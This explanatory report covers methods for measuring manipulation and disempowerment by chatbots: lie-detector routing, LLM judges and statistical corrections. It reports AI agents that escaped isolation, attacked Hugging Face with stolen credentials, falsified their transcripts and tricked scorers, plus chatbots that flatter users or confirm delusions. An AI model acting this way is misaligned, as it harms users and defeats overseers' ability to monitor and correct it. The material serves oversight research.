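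The results for GPT-4o-mini fit this forecast, but they come from yes-or-no questions with known answers. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to find out by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward, and that may take many more labels. Expensive labels also arrive slowly. Shlegeris compares this to finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Researchers can find jailbreaks, but each one takes so long that they cannot quickly check how a change to the model affects its behaviour.

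### Spending the careful labels where they count

A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by saving the careful labels for the replies that need them. Mallen and Belrose tried a version of this by buying correct labels for the examples the model was least confident about after training on weak labels. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. The method is less promising for systematic errors, because a model trained on thousands of labels that mark flattery as fine may repeat that mistake with high confidence.

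FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses a separate detector to choose the replies, in a method called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers first train a lie detector on replies they know to be truthful or deceptive. The detector is a simple classifier that scores how likely a reply is to be a lie, based on the numbers the model computes while processing it. During labelling, replies that score above a threshold go to an expensive, trustworthy labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. The researchers then train a preference model on the labels in the usual way. They don't use the detector as a reward, because a model trained directly against a detector can learn to evade it.

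The researchers simulated the labellers in this experiment instead of using people. The cheap labeller gives a lie 2 points and a truthful reply 1, and the trusted one gives a lie −1 and a truthful reply 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the cheap labeller therefore ranks an unflagged lie above the truth 73% of the time, and the trusted one ranks a flagged lie above it 12% of the time. The replies came from a collection of 65,000 examples in which a chatbot has sensitive information that it can reveal or hide. In one example, the chatbot is helping a woman organise a protest against a company and has information that her personal data has leaked to that company. When she asks how the preparations are going, the truthful reply mentions the leak, while a deceptive one tells her that everything looks strong.

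When the detector was set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, 34% of the smallest Llama model's replies after training were undetected lies, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The trend was robust only if the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers had the budget for only a few runs with the largest model. The result is still encouraging, because larger models might have become better at exploiting the detector. But one in seven of the largest model's replies was still an undetected lie, so catching nearly all the lies in the training data does not guarantee that few will get past the detector afterwards.

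When the detector missed at least a fifth of the lies, larger preference models learned the cheap labeller's bias better. Burns and colleagues found the opposite, with larger students copying fewer errors. The results probably differ because the simulated labeller always favoured undetected lies, and a consistent bias is much easier to learn than a small model's scattered mistakes. Real raters who like flattery may resemble the simulated labeller more than the small model. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the improvement with size mainly to larger models lying less before reinforcement learning began, which made up for the stronger bias in their preference models.

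A detector can wrongly flag many more truthful replies if it is trained on the wrong kind of data. In a summary of their work, Hollinsworth and colleagues report how often this happened at a threshold that caught 90% of lies. A detector trained on the same kind of conversations it was tested on wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. When it was trained on a different collection of lies, the figures were 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. Detectors also did badly when they were trained on text by other models and then tested on the chatbot's own replies. In one such case, they flagged more than half of the truthful replies.

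Suppose an equally good detector for manipulation screened a million replies, of which 760 (0.076%) were manipulative. It would catch 684 of them. With a false alarm rate of 0.3%, it would also send about 3,000 harmless replies to the careful labellers, who could easily handle that many. At 43%, it would send them about 430,000, and the company would have to pay for careful labelling of nearly half of all the replies. In both cases, the 76 manipulative replies that the detector missed would go to the cheap labellers.

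The researchers also tried a version without trusted labellers, in which every flagged reply gets a bad score. The trained models told about as few undetected lies as before, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues still recommend this version only when false alarms are rare. That seems wise, because they did not check whether the models lost other abilities, and a chatbot that gets a bad score for half of its honest replies may learn to avoid whatever those replies have in common.

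The experiment was easier than real labelling in some ways. Every comparison was between a truthful reply and a deceptive one, whereas real raters often compare two honest replies or two bad ones. The lies could also be recognised from the conversation itself, and the researchers expect that a judge model reading the text would have detected them better than their method did.

Manipulation also does not have to involve a lie, so a lie detector might miss the remark about loving fathers. To route manipulative replies in the same way, a developer would have to train a new detector on examples of manipulation. Those examples would need careful labels, but Google DeepMind's experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance on borderline replies.

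## Can AI systems do the reading?

Ten reviewers who each read a hundred conversations a day would need about six years to read 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues used language models to read that many conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Labels from judge models are cheap, but they contain errors too, and somebody has to measure how many there are and whether they are mostly false positives or false negatives.

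### Potential for disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues set out to measure disempowerment rather than manipulation. Disempowerment here covers distorted beliefs, and value judgements and actions that don't reflect a person's own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own ranking. Or it could draft a public comment that misses her position, so that submitting it wouldn't express her values.

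A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the models mostly graded the *potential* for each kind of distortion. The researchers compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

The grader rates distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions on separate scales, each running from none through mild and moderate to severe. On the belief scale, a chatbot that lets a wrong statistic pass gets "mild", and one that confirms a delusion gets "severe". The grader has written instructions to consider how often this happens, how sure the chatbot sounds, whether the user pushes back and how much is at stake. A financial decision counts as high-stakes if it involves more than $10,000 or a fifth of someone's assets, so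 the man's decision about his savings would probably qualify. Four more scales cover whether the user treats the chatbot as an authority, is attached to it, depends on it or is in a vulnerable state, any of which might make distortion more likely.

These scales catch some manipulation but miss some. An invented midnight deadline would count on the belief scale because it is fabricated information. The remark about loving fathers is harder to classify, because the scale for value judgements mainly describes users who hand their moral decisions over to the chatbot, and the man never asked for a verdict on himself as a father. The scales may also count conversations that involve no manipulation. A user who has the chatbot write all his messages to his girlfriend, and sends them unchanged, may get a high grade on the action scale although the chatbot only did what he asked. The rates that Sharma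 and colleagues found could therefore be higher or lower than the actual rate of manipulation.

### Four stages of reading

Having a large model grade 1.5 million conversations on seven scales would be expensive, so a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened them first. It discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers don't think a chatbot should empower people to carry out harmful plans. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

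The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these on the seven scales. Where it found a moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted.

In the third stage, the same model wrote short structured descriptions of what the chatbot and the user had done. In the fourth, a program converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program grouped the descriptions by their embeddings, and a language model then summarised each group, using illustrative quotes instead of the users' exact words.

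The summaries show researchers what happens in conversations they are not allowed to read. One describes chatbots that confirmed stories of persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. To fix the problem, a developer needs to know what it looks like, which a rate of 0.076% doesn't show.

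Grouping the conversations also exposed a mistake by the grader. The authority scale was meant to find users who submit to the chatbot, for example by calling it "Master". But in the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations in that analysis, users required the chatbot to call *them* master. The rates alone would not have shown that the count included these conversations.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 label the group summaries, and used the size of each group to estimate how common different patterns were. When a chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by flattering agreement, and rarely by making things up. The beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. The potential for distorting beliefs grew during most of these conversations, whereas the potential for distorting value judgements or actions usually stayed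 about the same. These estimates are indirect, because models described the conversations, summarised groups of those descriptions, and then labelled the summaries. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries did not always reflect the conversations accurately.

### What "within one level" hides

To validate Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, producing 350 labels. The model came within one level of the person's label 96.3% of the time, which Sharma and colleagues describe as high agreement, but it chose exactly the same level only 74.3% of the time. Of the 90 disagreements, 77 were by a single level.

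Agreement to within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale. If the person's labels were spread evenly over the scale, a grader that picked levels at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. A grader that always answered "moderate" would be within one level on every mild, moderate and severe conversation.

The larger problem is that the study's main figures are rates of *severe* cases, and severe is only one level above moderate. The researchers analysed about 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. At the rate they report, around 1,140 of these were severe, or about one for every five moderate ones. A grader that rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe would overstate the severe rate by about half, and all of its errors would count as "within one level". A grader that rated severe conversations as moderate would understate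 the rate. The two accuracy figures don't show which of these errors is more common.

The researchers chose Opus as the grader because it came within one level of the person's rating more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so 90.3% of the time. Sonnet matched the person exactly slightly more often (75.7%), so choosing by exact matches would have favored Sonnet. The researchers' choice is reasonable for avoiding gross errors, but it doesn't help distinguish moderate from severe.

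These comparisons also relied on one person's labels, so there is no way to tell how much a second person would have agreed. The students who read film dialogues for *MentalManip* often disagreed with each other. Each scale had only 50 labels, so an accuracy of 74% on one scale would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

All 50 conversations were in English and came from those that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers included many that looked severe so that they had enough serious cases to test the grader on, but the sample is little help in estimating false alarms in ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless. For false alarms to make up less than a tenth of the reported severe cases, the grader would have to wrongly grade fewer than 8 in 100,000 conversations as severe. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 39,000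 harmless conversations without one false alarm. Having people read a few hundred of the conversations graded severe and count the mistakes would take much less work, but for privacy reasons nobody read the conversations in the main sample.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the screening model by having the large model grade 5,000 rated conversations, including those the screening model would have discarded. The screening model would have discarded 12.07% of the conversations that the large model graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. This test used the large model's grades as the standard, and no person checked them, so it would not reveal a kind of distortion that both models overlook.

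On the three main scales, the screen lost 11.7%. If it lost the same share of severe cases in the main sample, the true rate for beliefs would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This correction may be too large, because the screen lost a smaller share of serious cases than of mild ones. With 1.5 million conversations, the sampling margin is only about plus or minus 0.004 percentage points, so the error from the screen alone could be more than twice that margin. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise estimates. Statistical methods can correct such rates, but they need trusted labels on conversations from the same traffic.

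### What the grades showed

Some of the study's findings depend less on how strict the grader is. The grader used the same instructions for every kind of conversation, so its strictness probably can't explain why moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was so much more common in conversations on relationships than in those on software. Conversations on health and on society and culture fell in between, at about 5% each. Moderate or severe potential was also generally more common when users depended more on the chatbot or seemed more vulnerable. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

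Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The grader found signs of *actual* distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. It found none for value judgements, but people seldom say in the same conversation that a chatbot has changed their sense of right and wrong. These figures are the least certain in the study. The researchers refined the instructions until the grader agreed with them on a handful of examples, and argued that a grader prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they scanned a larger collection.

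To see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues had the models grade over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the change in topics explains only part of the increase.

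The new models may have caused the sharp rise, which came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings. As models improve, for example, fewer people give a thumbs-down because the chatbot failed at a task, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones even if nothing else changes. The data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

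On all three main scales, users approved of conversations with potential for disempowerment more often than average. When there were signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, approval was still above average, but for distorted value judgements and actions it was far below. The method explains part of that gap, because the grader recognised distorted actions largely by the user's regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Still, a company that looked for harm by reading badly rated conversations would find many of the users who regretted a message and few of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy.

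The researchers then tested whether a preference model has the same preferences as the users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by having the user ask the chatbot to settle a moral question for them. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, Opus labelled every reply, and a preference model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the replies it rated highest. When it had more replies to pick from, the share of disempowering picks changed little. So this preference model doesn't seem to push a chatbot towards disempowering people as strongly as raw user ratings might, but it would not correct the behaviour either.

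Opus was a noisy grader in this test. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes to replies with the same advice because one added "but you know best". The researchers therefore caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. Claude models also wrote the conversations, replies and labels, so they may share blind spots that comparing them with each other would not reveal.

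### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

A grading scale is useful when someone can write the questions in advance, but after an incident, investigators may not yet know what to ask. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to message each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders tried to find out what the agents had done and why. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one works for Redwood Research, which researches AI safety.

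They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 were that long, one person working full time would need about 65 years to read them.

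The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR calls these "analysis agents", and they often directed other agents. The work used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the model), which OpenAI provided for free. That is around $300 per transcript, far less than 100 hours of a specialist's time would cost.

Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps, each searching every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to deceive people. The transcripts were too long for the model to read at once, so it read them in sections. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up their context in the transcripts, and wrote a report with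 its conclusions and the best examples. The investigators read reports and checked transcript passages themselves.

This left the investigators short of time to read the reports instead. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

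### Checking the analysis agents

One of the most useful checks was a small random sample. OpenAI had collected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell how much was missing. On their second visit, they drew 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the sender of each in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found the sender for only three of those. (OpenAI later found six.) The investigators reported that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysis agent traced 99 to an agent in the larger collection. With one failure in 100, the collection could still be missing around 5% of the messages.

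Other tasks were harder to check, and the results were mixed:

| Task for the AI models | What they produced | What checking showed |
|---|---|---|
| Work out when each action happened | An estimated time for every action | Median error of 12 seconds in about 139,000 tests, but the worst error was about nine hours |
| Find agents that considered alerting people | 10 hits | 3 to 6 were genuine |
| Find one type of automated message by its wording | 351 messages | METR expects that most are false alarms |
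| Distinguish tampering with records from tricking the program that scored the task | Two categories | The labels were so unreliable that METR merged the categories |

The investigators could test the estimated times thoroughly because some of the actual times were recorded. They hid a recorded time, had the program estimate it from the others, and compared the estimate with the record. Recorded times tend to be close together, so these tests are less informative about stretches with few of them. Most of the other questions called for judgement, and there were no correct answers to check the labels against. METR therefore has no equivalent of the 74.3% and 96.3% that Sharma and colleagues reported.

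The answers also depended on how strictly the investigators phrased the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their own records. Earlier versions, which had looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of interference, had put the figure at around 50%. The share of film dialogues counted as manipulative also depended on the counting rule.

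A sweep can also miss something important because nobody asked about it specifically. An early search for deception missed that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and added a dedicated sweep, which led them to at least 96 such transcripts but missed several cases that they found by other means. Someone who looks for manipulation with a list of eight cues could likewise miss a technique that the list doesn't cover. METR also had one analysis agent search the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims didn't hold up, but it found some real examples of conflict between agents.

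Some errors didn't involve judgement. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two collections of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes and written clearer and better calibrated reports, but it also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

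### Could the model have misled the investigators?

The investigators searched three times for signs that the agents had tried to deceive people. The first search covered 10 to 30 transcripts, the second covered all of the roughly 285 they had by then, and the third covered the full collection. The analysis agents reported that the agents under investigation had often thought about getting past automated checks but very rarely about avoiding detection by humans. In the clearest examples, agents wrote innocuous descriptions for harmful submissions to Hugging Face. METR cautions that the searches can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

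How reliable this result is depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts honestly and competently, and METR could not establish either. Sol was one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, and accounted for about 5% of those agents, so the investigators were relying on it to report misconduct by other copies of itself. They didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. They also say that reading transcripts full of agents helping each other might have made Sol more inclined to do the same.

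METR found clearer evidence of a milder problem, which was that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under a misleading description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because the other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent had played down the behaviour on purpose. But the model's errors tend to make the behaviour look less serious, so having ten copies of it read the same transcript would probably not remove them.

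A chatbot that pressures someone usually presents the pressure as concern for them, and a judge model that takes on the chatbot's point of view may accept this and miss the manipulation. Using a judge from another company would make collusion between copies of the same model less likely, but models that learned from similar text may still make similar mistakes. A more direct test is to plant known cases of manipulation among the transcripts, as with human reviewers, and count how many the judge reports. This would measure how many it misses, whatever the reason, provided it can't tell the planted transcripts from the real ones.

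### Outputs, reasoning and activations

What a model can find out also depends on what it is given to read. Sharma and colleagues gave theirs the conversation between the user and the chatbot. The METR and Redwood investigators also had the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while it works through a task, and used it to work out why agents had joined the attack. They could not run the main model involved, so they had no access to its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

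*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, on how long these sources will stay informative. The institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and NGOs, and reviewed the literature. It concludes that current methods largely work well on today's systems, but the properties they rely on are likely to erode and newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen.

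The chain of thought may be the easiest to lose. Developers could build models that reason entirely in their internal activations instead of in text, which the institute calls latent reasoning. The experts disagree about whether such designs will replace today's. If they do, an investigation like METR's would have to infer the agents' reasons from their actions and their messages to each other.

Losing a readable chain of thought would matter less for detecting manipulation of people, because a manipulative reply has to reach the person it is meant to influence, so appeals to guilt and false deadlines would still be in the transcript. The chain of thought is more useful for detecting whether a chatbot had an undisclosed aim, which some definitions of manipulation require. Even a readable chain of thought can be unreliable evidence of such an aim, as it was with the chatbots that Williams,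 Carroll and colleagues trained on user feedback.

Activations could partly make up for a missing chain of thought, but only if researchers can interpret them. UK AISI lists interpretable activations among the properties that may not last, and interpreting them is already difficult in some cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested lie detectors that rely on activations, and some raised far too many false alarms.

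That leaves what the system says and does. Experts disagree about whether it is enough to monitor an agent's actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones, or whether developers need stronger evidence beforehand that the model is safe. Evidence from tests is becoming harder to trust, since the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Conversations from real use contain no test to recognise, which is a good reason to keep reading them, as Sharma and colleagues did.

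UK AISI warns that some of these losses could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. A developer could track how informative the chain of thought is with fairly little effort. It could have a judge model label the same transcripts with and without the chain of thought, compare both sets of labels with trusted ones, and repeat this for each new model. If the chain of thought improves the judge's accuracy less with every release, it is becoming less informative.

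## How can a few trusted labels correct millions of machine labels?

A judge model can label every conversation a chatbot has, but the share it flags differs from the share that is manipulative. To estimate the difference, people with enough time, skill and information can label a small number of the same transcripts. Their labels, called trusted labels, serve as the standard, and statisticians have several ways of using them to correct the judge's figure for the transcripts nobody read.

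The judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. Suppose again that 0.076% of conversations are manipulative, and that the judge's sensitivity is 90%. In a million conversations, two levels of specificity would give these results:

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
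|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations flagged (of 760) | 684 | 684 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 9,992 |
| Rate the judge reports | 0.168% | 1.07% |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 6% |

The judge in the last column makes mistakes at the same rates as the human reviewers in the earlier example, and it still labels 99% of all conversations correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would be right even more often, because harmless conversations outnumber manipulative ones by about 1,300 to one. At that ratio, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than there are manipulative conversations.

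### Subtracting the false alarms

Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, and researchers now apply it to judge models. If p is the true prevalence, the share q that the judge flags consists of the cases it catches and the harmless conversations it flags by mistake:

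q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, and dividing by the denominator scales up the result to allow for missed cases. With the figures from the middle column, p = (0.00168 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00076, or 0.076%. The figures in the last column give the same answer, although the judge's uncorrected figure there was much less accurate.

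Nobody knows the judge's specificity exactly. Suppose the ten reviewers estimate it from 1,000 harmless transcripts and the judge flags none of them. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is four times the prevalence they want to measure.

The estimate is also very unstable. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% will flag none of the 1,000 transcripts 37% of the time, one of them 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. If it flags none, the reviewers will take its specificity to be 100% and put the prevalence at 0.187%. If it flags one, they will get the right answer. If it flags two or more, they will subtract more than the judge originally flagged, and the formula will give a negative prevalence.

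This happens in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether language models recommend titles that a catalogue doesn't contain. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, had more labels. Its judge was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged less than that. If a judge of manipulation had the same validation data, both rates in the table would be corrected to zero.

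The reviewers would need around 205,000 harmless validation transcripts to estimate a prevalence of 0.076% to within a fifth, even if they knew the judge's sensitivity exactly. They could get an equally good estimate without the judge by reading 126,000 random transcripts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a corrected judge beats human reading alone for the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can read an unlimited number of transcripts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% at a prevalence of 50%, 94% at 8%, and 99.92% at 0.076%. When they tested seven judge models on people's choices between chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, none was accurate enough, though the best came close. On an easier set of comparisons, one of the weaker judges was accurate enough.

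Trusted labels also help measure the remaining uncertainty. Most published intervals for judge-model results allow only for the random choice of test items. In a simulation where the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, such intervals almost never contained the true value. Intervals that also allowed for errors in the validation sample contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. On the Chatbot Arena data, intervals that allowed for both sources of error were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

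Reviewers can narrow the interval somewhat by choosing how to divide their validation labels between harmless and manipulative transcripts. When the judge flags very little, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of its specificity. In the example with 99.9% specificity, reviewers following the rule that Lee and colleagues derive would validate the judge on about 59 harmless transcripts for every manipulative one.

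### Adding back the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels every conversation, and people label a random sample of the same conversations. Counting "manipulative" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the estimate is:

judge's average over all conversations + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

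A case the judge missed adds 1 to the second sum, a false alarm subtracts 1, and an agreement adds nothing. If the judge flags too many cases, the second term is negative and roughly cancels the excess.

The method saves labels when the differences between human and judge labels vary less than the human labels themselves. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 8% of conversations, about as often as Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment in conversations on relationships, and the judge disagrees with the reviewers on about 4% of conversations, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The variance of the human labels is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The differences are 1 or −1 in 4% of conversations and 0 in the rest, and they average zero, so their variance is 0.04. The ratio of the variances is 1.84, so 1,000 human labels give about the same precision as 1,840 would without the judge.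 The margin of error with 1,000 labels falls from 1.7 percentage points to 1.2.

Angelopoulos and colleagues got savings of this size with real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the help of an image classifier and 449 without it. To show deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 instead of 35. The saving was much smaller in a study of health insurance, where they needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653.

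For rare behaviour the method can backfire. At a prevalence of 0.076%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity raises more false alarms than there are cases, so the differences vary *more* than the human labels do. A thousand labels would then do the work of only about 710, and the reviewers would have done better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

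human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all conversations − judge's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 gives plain human reading. The method picks the λ that minimizes the random error. In the example with 8% prevalence, the best λ is 0.73, and 1,000 labels give as precise an estimate as about 2,130 would with plain human reading. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, they would match about 1,130. At 0.076% prevalence, the best λ is 0.41 and 1,000 labels match about 1,580, but the reviewers would still need about 80,000 labels to estimate the prevalence to within a fifth.

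Both versions require the labelled transcripts to be a random sample of the conversations the reviewers want to know about. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge's labels also have to be independent of the human ones. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the reviewers on 1,000 transcripts, the judge will be more accurate on those transcripts than on the others. The developer then needs a fresh sample of human-labelled transcripts to correct the judge's labels.

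### Reading what the judge did not flag

People have to read some unflagged transcripts to find out how many cases the judge misses, because flagged transcripts show only how often its flags are correct. A team with little time might read only the flagged ones, since most of the cases are there. In the example with 99.9% specificity, that team would confirm 684 of the 1,683 flags and report a prevalence of 0.068%. It would report the same figure even if the judge had missed 7,600 cases instead of 76.

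Reviewers have to read many unflagged transcripts to learn much. If they read 2,000 and find no manipulation, then by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 1,500 missed cases, twice the actual total number of cases.

The ten reviewers could have the judge label a million randomly chosen conversations, then read all 1,683 that it flags, which would take them less than two days. They could spend another twenty days reading 20,000 of the unflagged conversations, chosen at random. Each of these stands for about 50 unflagged conversations, so each missed case they find counts as 50. They should expect to find one or two. Adding 50 or 100 to the 684 real cases among the flagged conversations would give an estimate between 0.073% and 0.078% of all conversations.

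With so few misses in the sample, the estimate depends heavily on chance, and the true prevalence could be as high as about 0.1%. It is unlikely to be much below 0.07%, because the reviewers have confirmed the flagged cases themselves. The margin of error is lopsided, but this method needs fewer than 22,000 labels, about a sixth of what random reading needs for a margin of a fifth. The less specific judge would produce about 10,700 flags, and the reviewers could read a random fifth and count each confirmed case five times.

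Reviewers should read flagged and unflagged transcripts in one shuffled queue, without knowing which ones the judge flagged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls the human labels towards it and so makes the judge look more accurate than it is. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also sampled separately by the judge's verdict, but hid the verdict from the raters and then used weights to correct for oversampling rare categories. A mixed queue may also keep reviewers more alert, because about one transcript in 32 would be manipulative, compared with one in 1,300 in a purely random sample.

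A well-designed sample can still contain too few cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for rule violations in transcripts of AI agents taking tests. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each test, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of sensitivity had wide margins of error.

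If the judge gives scores instead of a yes or no, reviewers can read a larger share of the transcripts that fell just short of a flag. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies this approach to social media posts and similar content. A risk score sets each item's chance of being sampled, and weights then correct for the uneven sampling. The score is never used as a label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In that system, a language model labels the sampled items, and people regularly check it against trusted labels because its behaviour can drift.

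The unflagged group matters most when the detector fails completely. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as the chatbot treating items as in the cart when they weren't. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here because it scales up the flagged share, which was zero.

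The language model that scored these conversations could detect some such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it flagged a suspected bug in 125, but the company had not connected its scores to the check that decided whether a conversation passed. The model also had no category for most of these defects, and filed nearly all of its notes about orders and carts under "brand voice". A team that finds a sensitivity near zero should therefore look at how the system handles the judge's output before replacing the judge.

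Zhang and colleagues also found that the automatic evaluation was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than problems that depended on several turns. A judge of manipulation could have the same weakness, catching most false deadlines but little of the pressure that builds over a long conversation. Its sensitivity would then be an average across kinds of manipulation and would change with their mix.

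### When the old correction no longer fits

Validation labels are expensive, so companies would like to keep using the ones they have. Whether this works depends on what has changed since they collected the labels.

If only the prevalence has changed between the validation set and real traffic, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, as Lee and colleagues show, but prediction-powered inference does not. Suppose a team makes half the transcripts in its validation set manipulative to get plenty of cases. On that set, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags about 5 percentage points too few transcripts. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the judge's flag rate on real traffic, giving a prevalence of 5.1% when the true figure is 0.076%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would get the right answer from the same set, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity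 don't depend on the share of manipulative transcripts in it.

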